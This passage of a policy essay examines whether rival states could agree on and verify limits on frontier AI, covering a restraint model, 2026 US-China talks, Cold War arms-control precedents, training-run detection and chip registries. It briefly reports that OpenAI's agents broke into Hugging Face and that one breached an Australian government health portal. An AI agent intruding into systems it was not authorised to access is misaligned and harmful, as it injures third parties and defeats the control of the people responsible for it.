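If the state could discover the rival's cheating early enough to respond, only undetected cheating would put it behind. With the same chance of detection on both sides, the condition is then

p × L > g + q × (1 − p) × D

The table keeps the gain at 10 and the loss on being caught at 30, and sets the loss from falling behind at 200.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Detection needed if discovery comes too late | Detection needed if discovery comes in time |
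|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | Restraint fails | 60% |
| 20% | Restraint fails | 71% |

A small suspicion can destroy an agreement that would otherwise hold. If cheating would be discovered too late, a 10 percent chance that the rival is cheating is enough, even if both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. Stiffer penalties help less than they seem to, because a state with a decisive lead could refuse to accept them. Early detection helps much more because it deters cheating and reassures the side that complies.

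### How much a lead is worth

The argument from rivalry depends heavily on *D*, how much a state loses by falling behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous a race would be. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off the internet, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, so its government would have less reason to fear its rival's lead.

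In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies in effect that governments act on what they believe. Leaders who expect a rival to gain a disarming advantage may take drastic steps even if the advantage is imaginary. In the model, the decisions of ministers and generals depend on their own estimate of *D*, and nobody can test whether that estimate is too high.

The gain from racing may also be lower than it looks. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious use, argues in the collection that competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. If a rushed system is likely to cause a catastrophe at home, a government has a selfish reason to slow down. In the extreme case, *g* is negative and the government would hold back even without inspections. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because the most dangerous period is the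 uncertain one before AGI arrives, when each side can badly misjudge the other. Her argument depends on transparency, which rivals have little reason to offer while they are competing.

The leading state and the one behind it also want different limits. A cap on capability lets the follower catch up to the cap, whereas a freeze keeps it behind. This problem arose in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. It would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before making any. The Soviet government refused, and serious limits on the two arsenals came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

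### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that this would let China catch up, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report of 20 September (Sedensky, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to the United States slowing down alone. It has less force against a slowdown that China also accepts, although the United States would still lose its lead under a cap.

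On 25 and 26 September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which are nearly identical and do not limit what companies or armies may build.

The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no legal force, and doesn't cap what the companies may build. It does nothing by itself to reassure China, but it could make a later agreement between the two countries easier, because auditors at American companies would give the US government something to report.

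Bessent described more ambitious plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

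The Shenzhen meeting produced friendlier language but few details. Trump said that he and Xi wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The claim of an agreement on military decisions therefore rests mainly on Bessent's interview.

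Three days before the leaders met, the United States extended its chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes further agreement harder.

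This evidence suggests that neither government is ready to limit its most capable models, but both seem willing to reduce the risk of an accident or a misunderstanding. Recent incidents give them reason to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later reported that one had breached a government health portal. The governments have another reason if Fearon is right to expect that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that neither government could escape by leading the race.

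There are also signs that Beijing isn't racing at full speed. It turned away American chips that Chinese companies wanted, and Chan says its main aim is to use AI across the economy. If American officials overestimate China's desire for a decisive lead, better information could lower their fear and make restraint easier. But they would have to believe it, and Bessent still calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

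### What Cold War rivals agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union had at least as much reason to distrust each other, but they still limited their nuclear weapons. They set up a direct communications link in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to identify, because they couldn't agree on inspections.

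In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Both relied on satellites to count launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. The treaty on missile defence also dealt with the fear of a decisive lead. A country with good enough defences might have thought it could strike first and survive the reply, so the treaty kept both sides vulnerable by restricting those defences. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their sites.

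The Soviet record fits the restraint condition quite well. In the 1970s the Soviet Union largely kept within launcher limits that American satellites could check, while it secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of a convention that had no inspectors. It distrusted the United States equally in both cases, but was far less likely to be caught violating the convention. When it also broke the missile-defence treaty, by building a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, American satellites found the station in 1983. Soviet officials eventually admitted the breach and agreed to take the station down.

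These agreements show that rivals can limit a technology their armed forces prize, but they give less support for a limit on frontier AI. The first cap on missile launchers came 27 years after Hiroshima, when each side could already destroy the other, and it let both keep their arsenals. It also let them improve their missiles, and over the next decade both countries added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile. The agreements did not last. The final treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised to discuss nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement.

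The treaties also never limited computing, although better computers improved the weapons on both sides. Instead, the United States and its allies used export controls to try to keep advanced computers from the Soviet Union.

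## Why compliance with limits on AI is hard to verify

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, and the two governments never agreed on a number. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley points out, each visit would also have given foreign inspectors a chance to spy.

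Limits on AI would raise the same conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets, probably in a worse form. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe theorize that whether states can resolve this conflict depends on two properties of the technology, and they expect AI to do badly on both.

### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether people develop or deploy it differently, and how long it takes to convert one version into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but many military drones look like civilian ones. When outsiders can't tell the two apart, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so its rival needs better intelligence or inspectors with more access.

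Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration makes inspections riskier for the inspected state, because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Suppose two countries ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. Inspectors who search a commercial drone factory for hidden weapons could also learn how its power systems work and how many military drones it could make in a war.

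States can usually cope with one of these problems at a time. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. Nuclear limits do need inspectors, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and outsiders can't establish its purpose without going in. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are so isolated from the rest of industry and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they feared losing were all nuclear ones.

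Limits are hardest to verify when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors then need so much access to detect cheating that they would see more than a government will tolerate. Arms control agreements are least likely in this "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Missile silos from about 1970: treaties, at first without inspectors | Warships and aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
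| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: treaty with intrusive inspections | Biology since 1953: treaty without inspections. AI: the theory predicts failure |

### The historical evidence

The theory draws on 24 weapon technologies, which Vaynman and Volpe divide into 29 cases because some changed over time. They rate 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biology since 1953. Of these, only biology led to a treaty, and that convention still has no inspectors.

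The most convincing cases are technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

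Other scholars give more of the credit to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. According to a 1971 intelligence estimate, the change since then was in the rockets themselves.

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft as the technology developed. The first satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts could generally work out what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American activities in space.

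Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The same governments signed two treaties limiting missiles in that period, so their hostility can't fully explain the failures.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but their own table records no attempt to limit them, so verification may never have been the obstacle. Chemical technology fits the theory less well. They give it the same ratings as modern biology: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, armies use it for only a few missions, and it is very common in industry. Yet they put biology, but not chemical technology, in the dead zone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections. The chemical industry pressed for rules to protect its trade secrets and then accepted the resulting system. Wide civilian use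 evidently doesn't rule out inspections, at least when the armed forces have few other secrets in the same buildings.

AI is not one of the study's 29 cases. The study leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity, communications and cryptology, and it treats AI as a similar enabling technology. Its remarks about AI come in the conclusion and are a forecast.

### The forecast for AI

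Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need to examine its inner workings. Governments would refuse, because the same code might reveal something about their other weapons or their companies' products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they build. They admit that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

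The two political scientists developed the argument in their chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Inspectors would probably need access to the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using the model. AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a state could fit missile launchers to an automated cargo ship that still looked like other cargo ships.

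The 2025 chapter's remedy is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would design military AI to be recognisable. Members might mark military systems cryptographically, run them on special chips or keep them on separate networks, and would share military AI only with countries that did the same. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical firms had a similar reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

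A cartel of this kind would not limit how capable AI becomes. Governments would also choose which systems to mark, so inspectors would still have to look for unmarked ones. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it could work only if a secret lead in AI were short and gave no overwhelming advantage.

Pessimists also argue that AI lacks the chokepoints of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. That is true of software but not of the best chips, which only a few factories can make. That chokepoint allows a different kind of limit. An agreement could cap the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose, and inspectors would then only have to measure each run, not determine whether it was military or civilian.

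A cap on size would remove much of the distinguishability problem, but it would have the serious drawback of restricting medical research as well as weapons research. It would also leave the secrecy problem largely in place. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biology for this reason. A cluster is a large industrial site that uses a lot of power, but the same machines may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. To measure a run, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips were used, and data on the traffic between them. They could also learn from this information how fast the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work.

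### Where a model's purpose shows

Some parts of an AI system reveal its purpose better than others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by an OpenAI employee, applies the idea of distinguishability to each stage of building a foundation model.

Algorithms get the lowest rating, because the same methods serve every purpose and companies keep the details secret. Training data rates only slightly higher. Inspectors can learn almost nothing about a model's purpose from the general text it was trained on, but they may learn a lot from the smaller set of examples used to adapt it. For example, labelled satellite pictures of missile launchers would be hard to explain as training data for a commercial product. However, adapting a model takes few resources, so a state could show inspectors a civilian model and convert it after they left.

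Computing power rates between low and medium for ease of verification. Outsiders may be able to see a large data centre, but its chips are general-purpose. Military hardware rates highest, because a missile has a recognisable shape and can do only a few things. Hickey therefore thinks governments would do better to limit the weapons that carry AI than the models.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the destruction of banned weapons. Inspectors could not use these methods to confirm which AI model a weapon runs, because its owner could load different software the next day.

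Nuclear inspectors could also rely on instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The treaty banned only the SS-20. A detector could tell them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, and both sides accepted the reading. No instrument can do this for a file of weights. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts on both sides to accept.

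### What an inspector could observe

Whether anyone could verify "a limit on AI" depends heavily on what it limits.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers, chips installed in data centres | Smuggled chips and undeclared sites |
| Training runs | Buildings, power use and heat from outside; chip records and network traffic from inside | Runs that the owner splits up, slows down or disguises as other work |
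| Weights | Files on the computers that inspectors may examine | Any other copy |
| Capabilities | Results of tests that inspectors run on a declared model | Skills that the tests miss, later changes to the model, undeclared models |
| Uses | Weapons on display, attacks and other visible effects | Planning, intelligence analysis and software loaded after a visit |

Chips are the easiest to verify. Weights are the hardest, because an inspector can never show that no copy exists elsewhere.

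Testing a model's capabilities would expose fewer secrets than examining its code. Hickey proposes a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Each side would run agreed tests on the other's models. Testing models already on sale would reveal little that the public couldn't find out anyway. A government would be much less willing to submit a military model, especially if the results showed that it could find the other side's mobile nuclear launchers.

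Tests also show only what a model did during the test. If it failed a task, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. For an agreement between rivals, the bigger problem is that the model's owner may have a better one that wasn't tested.

### A secret training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a government decides to carry one out in secret. Each of its chips delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about as many as an H100. The work required is

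10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Finishing in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts.

If better methods later produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the government needs only a tenth of the chips and power.

| | Original run | After a tenfold efficiency gain |
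|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips for 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Power | 45 megawatts | 4.5 megawatts |
| American homes with the same average demand | About 37,000 | About 3,700 |

Outsiders could probably notice the larger site, because it needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which take months to build and show up in satellite pictures. Hickey lists power use, water use and heat as possible signs of training. But a commercial data centre that answers customers' questions produces the same signs, so analysts could use the pictures only to decide where to ask for an inspection. The government could also hide its 32,000 chips inside a bigger site that it had declared for ordinary work.

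The smaller site would probably go unnoticed. Many factories also use 4.5 megawatts, and the chips could fit into an existing building with no visible change. A chip registry might reveal them, but only if it were very accurate, because the government would need just half a percent as many chips as were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

The smaller training run would also be legal unless the parties had lowered the treaty's limit. If they had, inspectors would have to find sites that they can't see from outside.

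Even without better methods, a government could avoid attention by spreading the original run over more time or across several sites. About 8,000 chips could do it in a year, using 11 megawatts. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each could do it in 90 days if the connections between them were good enough.

Inspectors also have to arrive before a training run ends. If they visit a site at random moments, once every six months on average, the chance that at least one visit falls during a 90-day run is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. With an average of one visit a month, it is 95 percent. A 39 percent chance would barely be enough to deter a state that stands to lose three times as much if caught as it gains by cheating. These figures assume that inspectors know about the site and recognise the run when they see it. More frequent visits can't catch a run at a site that nobody has declared or discovered.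 Daley adds that finding a run after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

### Registries, inspections and chips that report

Supporters of verification reply that governments could track chips from the start, without depending on satellites, because the chips come from a small number of factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI, describes a "Compute Pause Button" for halting dangerous training runs. A worldwide registry would record where each advanced chip goes, and sellers would have to check who their customers are. Inspectors could then compare the registry with what they find in a data centre.

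The group also wants controls inside the chips. One version would cap the amount of training a chip can do. Another, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner obtained a new code. A third would let chips exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster from many small ones. An expert panel would lower the compute limit whenever tests showed that better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less.

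A less drastic idea is hardware that reports how it is used without restricting it. A chip would produce a signed record showing that a run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the data. Inspectors could check the signature to confirm that nobody had altered the record. This would ease the conflict between verification and secrecy, if the record revealed nothing else.

Daley suspects that inspections would reveal more than they are meant to. Even a series of daily totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchases, or store them until a better AI system could extract more. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept, but he says that whether any system could achieve this against another government is conjecture.

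The proposals mix existing tools with ones that nobody has yet built.

| Part of the system | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and checks on customers | In use | Individual governments run them, mostly against rivals |
| Satellite pictures of large sites | In use | They can't show what the chips are doing |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposed; mainly a matter of record-keeping | Smuggled chips, chips already sold, and China's consent |
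| Inspection of data centres | A familiar method in other fields, but unproven for a treaty on AI | Protecting unrelated secrets |
| Chips that prove their identity and software | Partly available in Nvidia's recent data-centre chips | They don't measure a whole training run |
| Reports that reveal only compliance | Research demonstrations on a few narrow tasks | A hostile government with time and money |
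| Built-in limits on training | Needs years of work | Tamper-proof design, and replacing older chips |

Registries and inspections could therefore start well before the special hardware is ready. They would work best against large, fairly careless violations, which also need the most chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

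Limits built into chips under a treaty would have to withstand an unusually capable attacker, the government they were meant to restrain. An ordinary security chip has to resist a thief who may have it for an afternoon, but this government would own the building where the chips were kept, and its engineers could take apart as many as they liked. If they found a way to disable the limits, they could use it on thousands of chips. Even a perfect design would apply only to new chips at first, and a government could keep its old ones running for years.

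The amount of certainty that governments demand matters as much as the equipment. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible but difficult, and it might have left other evidence, yet opponents treated the possibility as a reason to reject a ban. Daley expects the same argument over training runs. A government worried about spying will restrict access, which will make its rival less sure of compliance. The rival will then demand more access, and the first government will worry more about spying.

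A less ambitious agreement would require less certainty about compliance. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still carry them out. An undeclared run would be a violation, but failing to detect one would matter less than under a cap, because neither side would have given up development. The arrangement would appeal only to governments that expected any lead to be small or temporary, since a country that hoped to win outright would not want to announce its progress.

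Fujimoto and Benz likewise suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to measures that build confidence through openness without setting limits. Technical work could begin in the meantime. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, because two decades is far too long for a technology that changes so quickly.

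## Whether AI is enough like encryption for the conclusion to follow

The pessimistic case is that AI will resist governance because other technologies that are easy to copy, profitable, wanted by militaries and hard to inspect have resisted it. This argument works only if AI shares the features that actually made earlier controls fail.

Encryption seems to have resisted control because it could be copied freely and because restrictions lost companies business. Military and commercial value can't be enough on their own to make a technology resist control. Nuclear technology had both, and the same plants could serve armies and power companies, yet only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

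### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer rates nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on the characteristics he considers most relevant to governance. He rates genetic engineering as it was at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference. The last two columns below rate a frontier model on the same characteristics, during training and once its weights are public. Those ratings are not Vermeer's.

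| | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier model in training | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people dispute how large | Same |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes | No, since they can start from the file |
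| Physical assets that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for large-scale use |

On these tests, a frontier model in training looks like nuclear technology, and a model with public weights looks very much like encryption. A developer can turn the first into the second in an afternoon by posting the weights online. Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them", though he doesn't divide it this way.

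His most general finding is that governments control physical things better than information. He counts classification and patents as important tools, but effective regimes have concentrated on objects that someone can watch or withhold. The United States tried to control both material and information with the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and forbade Americans to exchange information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Control of the material lasted much longer than control of the information, because nobody could take back a secret once it was out, and a country with enough scientists could rediscover it.

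### The parts of AI and their precedents

A forecast about "AI" therefore depends on which part of it the forecaster has in mind.

| Part of AI | Closest precedent | What the precedent suggests | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Academic cryptography | Governments can't recall them | Reading a paper isn't enough to train a frontier model |
| Private weights | Secret weapon designs | Secrecy may hold for years, but a leak is permanent | A thief can run weights without manufacturing anything |
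| Published weights | PGP | Rules don't reach private copies | The largest models need an expensive server |
| Hosted models | Internet intermediaries | A government can reach the provider, as the US order to Anthropic did in June 2026 | Rivals can learn from the answers |
| Chips | Centrifuges and other nuclear equipment | Suppliers who act together can deny them for years | Better methods keep reducing the number needed |
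| Large data centres | Uranium enrichment plants | Outsiders can find the biggest ones and ask to inspect them | One building may serve thousands of unrelated customers |
| Uses | Medicines and aircraft | Regulators can license firms and courts can punish them | Some users don't fear punishment |

No precedent covers more than one row of the table. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also uses several precedents, comparing AI with nuclear technology for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads.

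A pessimist can reply that the parts depend on each other. Strict control of chips and data centres achieves little if anyone can download the model they produce, so the hardest part to control may decide the outcome. This is a good argument about who will eventually possess a model. But someone has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and training depends on the parts that most resemble nuclear technology. Encryption had no such stage, and Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP without anything a government could have withheld.

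### Ordinary computers and data centres

In the 1990s people could write and run encryption software on any personal computer, so a government that wanted to stop its domestic use would have had to supervise nearly every computer in the country. Training frontier AI models uses a tiny share of the world's hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A licensing rule for those chips would therefore affect very few computer users.

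The amount of hardware has also grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Belfield thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030, but it would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of the largest nuclear power stations. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, extend the cost trends to 2032 and find that training one leading system would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. They add that nobody could spend this much without immense returns. If costs rose even part of the way to that level, governments would have very few developers to watch.

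Pessimists answer that only the first developer needs all this equipment. Others can later download a finished model or train an equally good one for less. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five developments that weaken rules based on compute: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open weights. It argues that governance should no longer focus on compute alone, because these developments are less visible to regulators and harder to control.

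The need for data centres therefore makes only the newest capabilities easier to restrict than encryption was.

### Danger to other people

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. An encrypted message doesn't injure anyone by itself, though police did warn that criminals would use encryption to hide. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's network, or helps someone grow a pathogen, endangers people who never chose to use it. Vermeer thinks the spread of encryption probably posed smaller national-security risks than those now being discussed for AI.

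This difference could make AI controls more popular. Voters generally accept strict rules on explosives, which can kill bystanders, but would object to a rule that weakened their own door locks.

Public support requires some agreement that the danger is real. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, films of later nuclear tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl left the public with a fear that Vermeer thinks AI may never produce. Writing in 2024, he found the catastrophic scenarios for AI less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. He also notes that the industry, including many of the letter's own signatories, promptly ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

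The evidence of danger has since become more concrete, most obviously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But four months later, President Trump still opposed global rules that might hold AI back. AI also protects many of its users, for example by finding flaws in their software before an attacker does. Those users could complain about limits on AI for the same reason that businesses complained about weak encryption.

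Vermeer allows that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change the politics. But support for regulation would then be strongest after the incident, when people might already have copied the model responsible. A government that acts late on plutonium can still lock up what remains, but if a model's weights are public, it could only restrict the next model and punish misuse of the old one.

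### Kennedy's forecast

Nuclear weapons once seemed about to spread widely too. When asked on 21 March 1963 whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons.

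By 1970 China had joined the original four nuclear powers, and Israel almost certainly had too, though it has never confirmed this. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The total reached ten only after South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own.

Kennedy included the condition "unless we are successful" in the remark that people often cite as a failed prediction. He was arguing for a treaty, and in August he got one that covered most kinds of test. If a warning persuades people to act, we can't judge it only by whether the disaster happened.

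Kennedy's numbers may also have been too high from the start. Eighteen months earlier, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) had concluded that, apart from the countries already pursuing weapons, no non-communist state had decided to start a programme. It named Sweden and India as countries that might start one in time to have a usable weapon before 1971, but neither had one by then. If the analysts were right, part of the gap between what Kennedy feared and what happened is due to his overestimate rather than to successful policy.

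American officials paid close attention to why governments might want the bomb. In his memorandum *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) described going nuclear as a complex political and military decision made at the highest level of each government. He wanted American policy to directly address the reasons that mattered to each government. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, thought a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubted that other countries would abstain indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race.

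The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. It pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, so a government could show its neighbours that it wasn't building weapons and gain some confidence that they weren't either.

### How much scarcity contributed

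Physics also made nuclear technology easier to control. *Governability by design*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the properties of uranium-235 a "happy accident". Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few percent, whereas weapons need far more, so inspectors can use the enrichment level to distinguish civilian from military work. The post argues that control would have been much harder if plutonium or thorium had been the main fuel.

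According to Vermeer, dozens of countries could have made or acquired nuclear weapons, so scarcity can't explain why Sweden, West Germany and Japan have none. Alliances, treaties and domestic politics are probably the main reasons such rich states went without them. Scarcity is a better explanation of why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, since treaties don't bind such groups and nobody can offer them alliances. It also gave diplomats time, because a state usually needs years and large plants to produce its first fissile material. How much each factor contributed is guesswork, since there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz notes that scholars who draw lessons from it acknowledge this problem.

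The comforting part of this history applies to AI capabilities that only a few companies and governments hold. Another government can bargain with each of them, threaten them or offer them incentives, as Rostow recommended, but it can't do that with everyone who has downloaded a model's weights. Public weights remove the scarcity that kept nuclear weapons from small groups, which diplomacy is least able to influence.

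### Training as enrichment

Supporters of chip controls think uranium enrichment is a better precedent for AI than encryption. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That figure probably overstates how much compute matters, because the largest models also tend to be the newest and to use the best methods.

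Belfield makes the strongest claim about supply. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. On this measure, AI's essential equipment is easier to deny than nuclear equipment.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that lack international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states whose oversight of AI had passed an international check. A state could not easily stock up on chips and then leave, because chips become outdated within a few years. Belfield expects critics to call the scheme unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, because it would allow some states a dangerous capability and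 deny it to others.

AI chips, like uranium centrifuges, also have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how long it runs and how its owner arranges it, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Governments still found ways to inspect enrichment, though chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

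A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes AI and nuclear technology as "more different than alike", though it accepts the central similarity that both need finite physical inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, but a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it can be used to train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. A data centre is then like an enrichment plant. Model weights would correspond to the enriched uranium, but the analogy fails for them.

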